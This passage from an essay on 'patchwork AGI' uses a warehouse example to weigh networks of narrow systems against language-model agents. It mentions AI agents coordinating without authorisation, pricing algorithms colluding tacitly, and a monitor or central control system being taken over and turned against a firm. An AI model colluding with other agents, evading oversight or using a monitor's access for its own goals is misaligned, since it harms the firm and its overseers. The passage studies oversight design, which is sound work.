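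The three systems in the warehouse are unlikely to combine into a patchwork AGI. A picking controller that accepts an item number and a shelf cannot search a directory or request help from another system. The hypothesis is much more plausible for agents built on language models, which can already communicate, use tools and delegate. In 2026, groups of AI agents coordinated with one another without authorisation. Removing the general supervisor therefore protects a firm more if its other systems are narrow controllers than if they are language models.

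Narrow systems can still do harm together. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating directly. This kind of harm doesn't require general capability in any component or in the group.

They also think a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulating transactions between agents may be more practical than aligning one system's hidden reasoning. A firm could restrict what each agent may access, keep records that nobody can alter, and automatically halt abnormal activity. This supports Drexler's preference for separate roles. But the protections must not all fail in the same way, so correlated errors matter here too, especially where AI judges decide whether an agent has met its obligations. The central system that controls the protections is another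 weak point, because anyone who took it over could switch them off or turn them against the firm. A general supervisor with authority over every system in a warehouse would be a similar target.

Somebody also has to watch the network. Agents may interact too often for people to follow, so Tomašev and colleagues expect human overseers to need special software and AI. Some patterns of interaction will be new, and a broad model has an advantage over fixed rules in spotting them. A firm that removes its general supervisor may therefore still want a general model as a monitor, though with much less authority than Ngo's overseer. The monitor might be able to read the records and stop the trucks, but not order stock, move robots or sign contracts. A flaw in it might then stop an afternoon's deliveries, but the monitor would have few ways to use the other systems for goals of its own.
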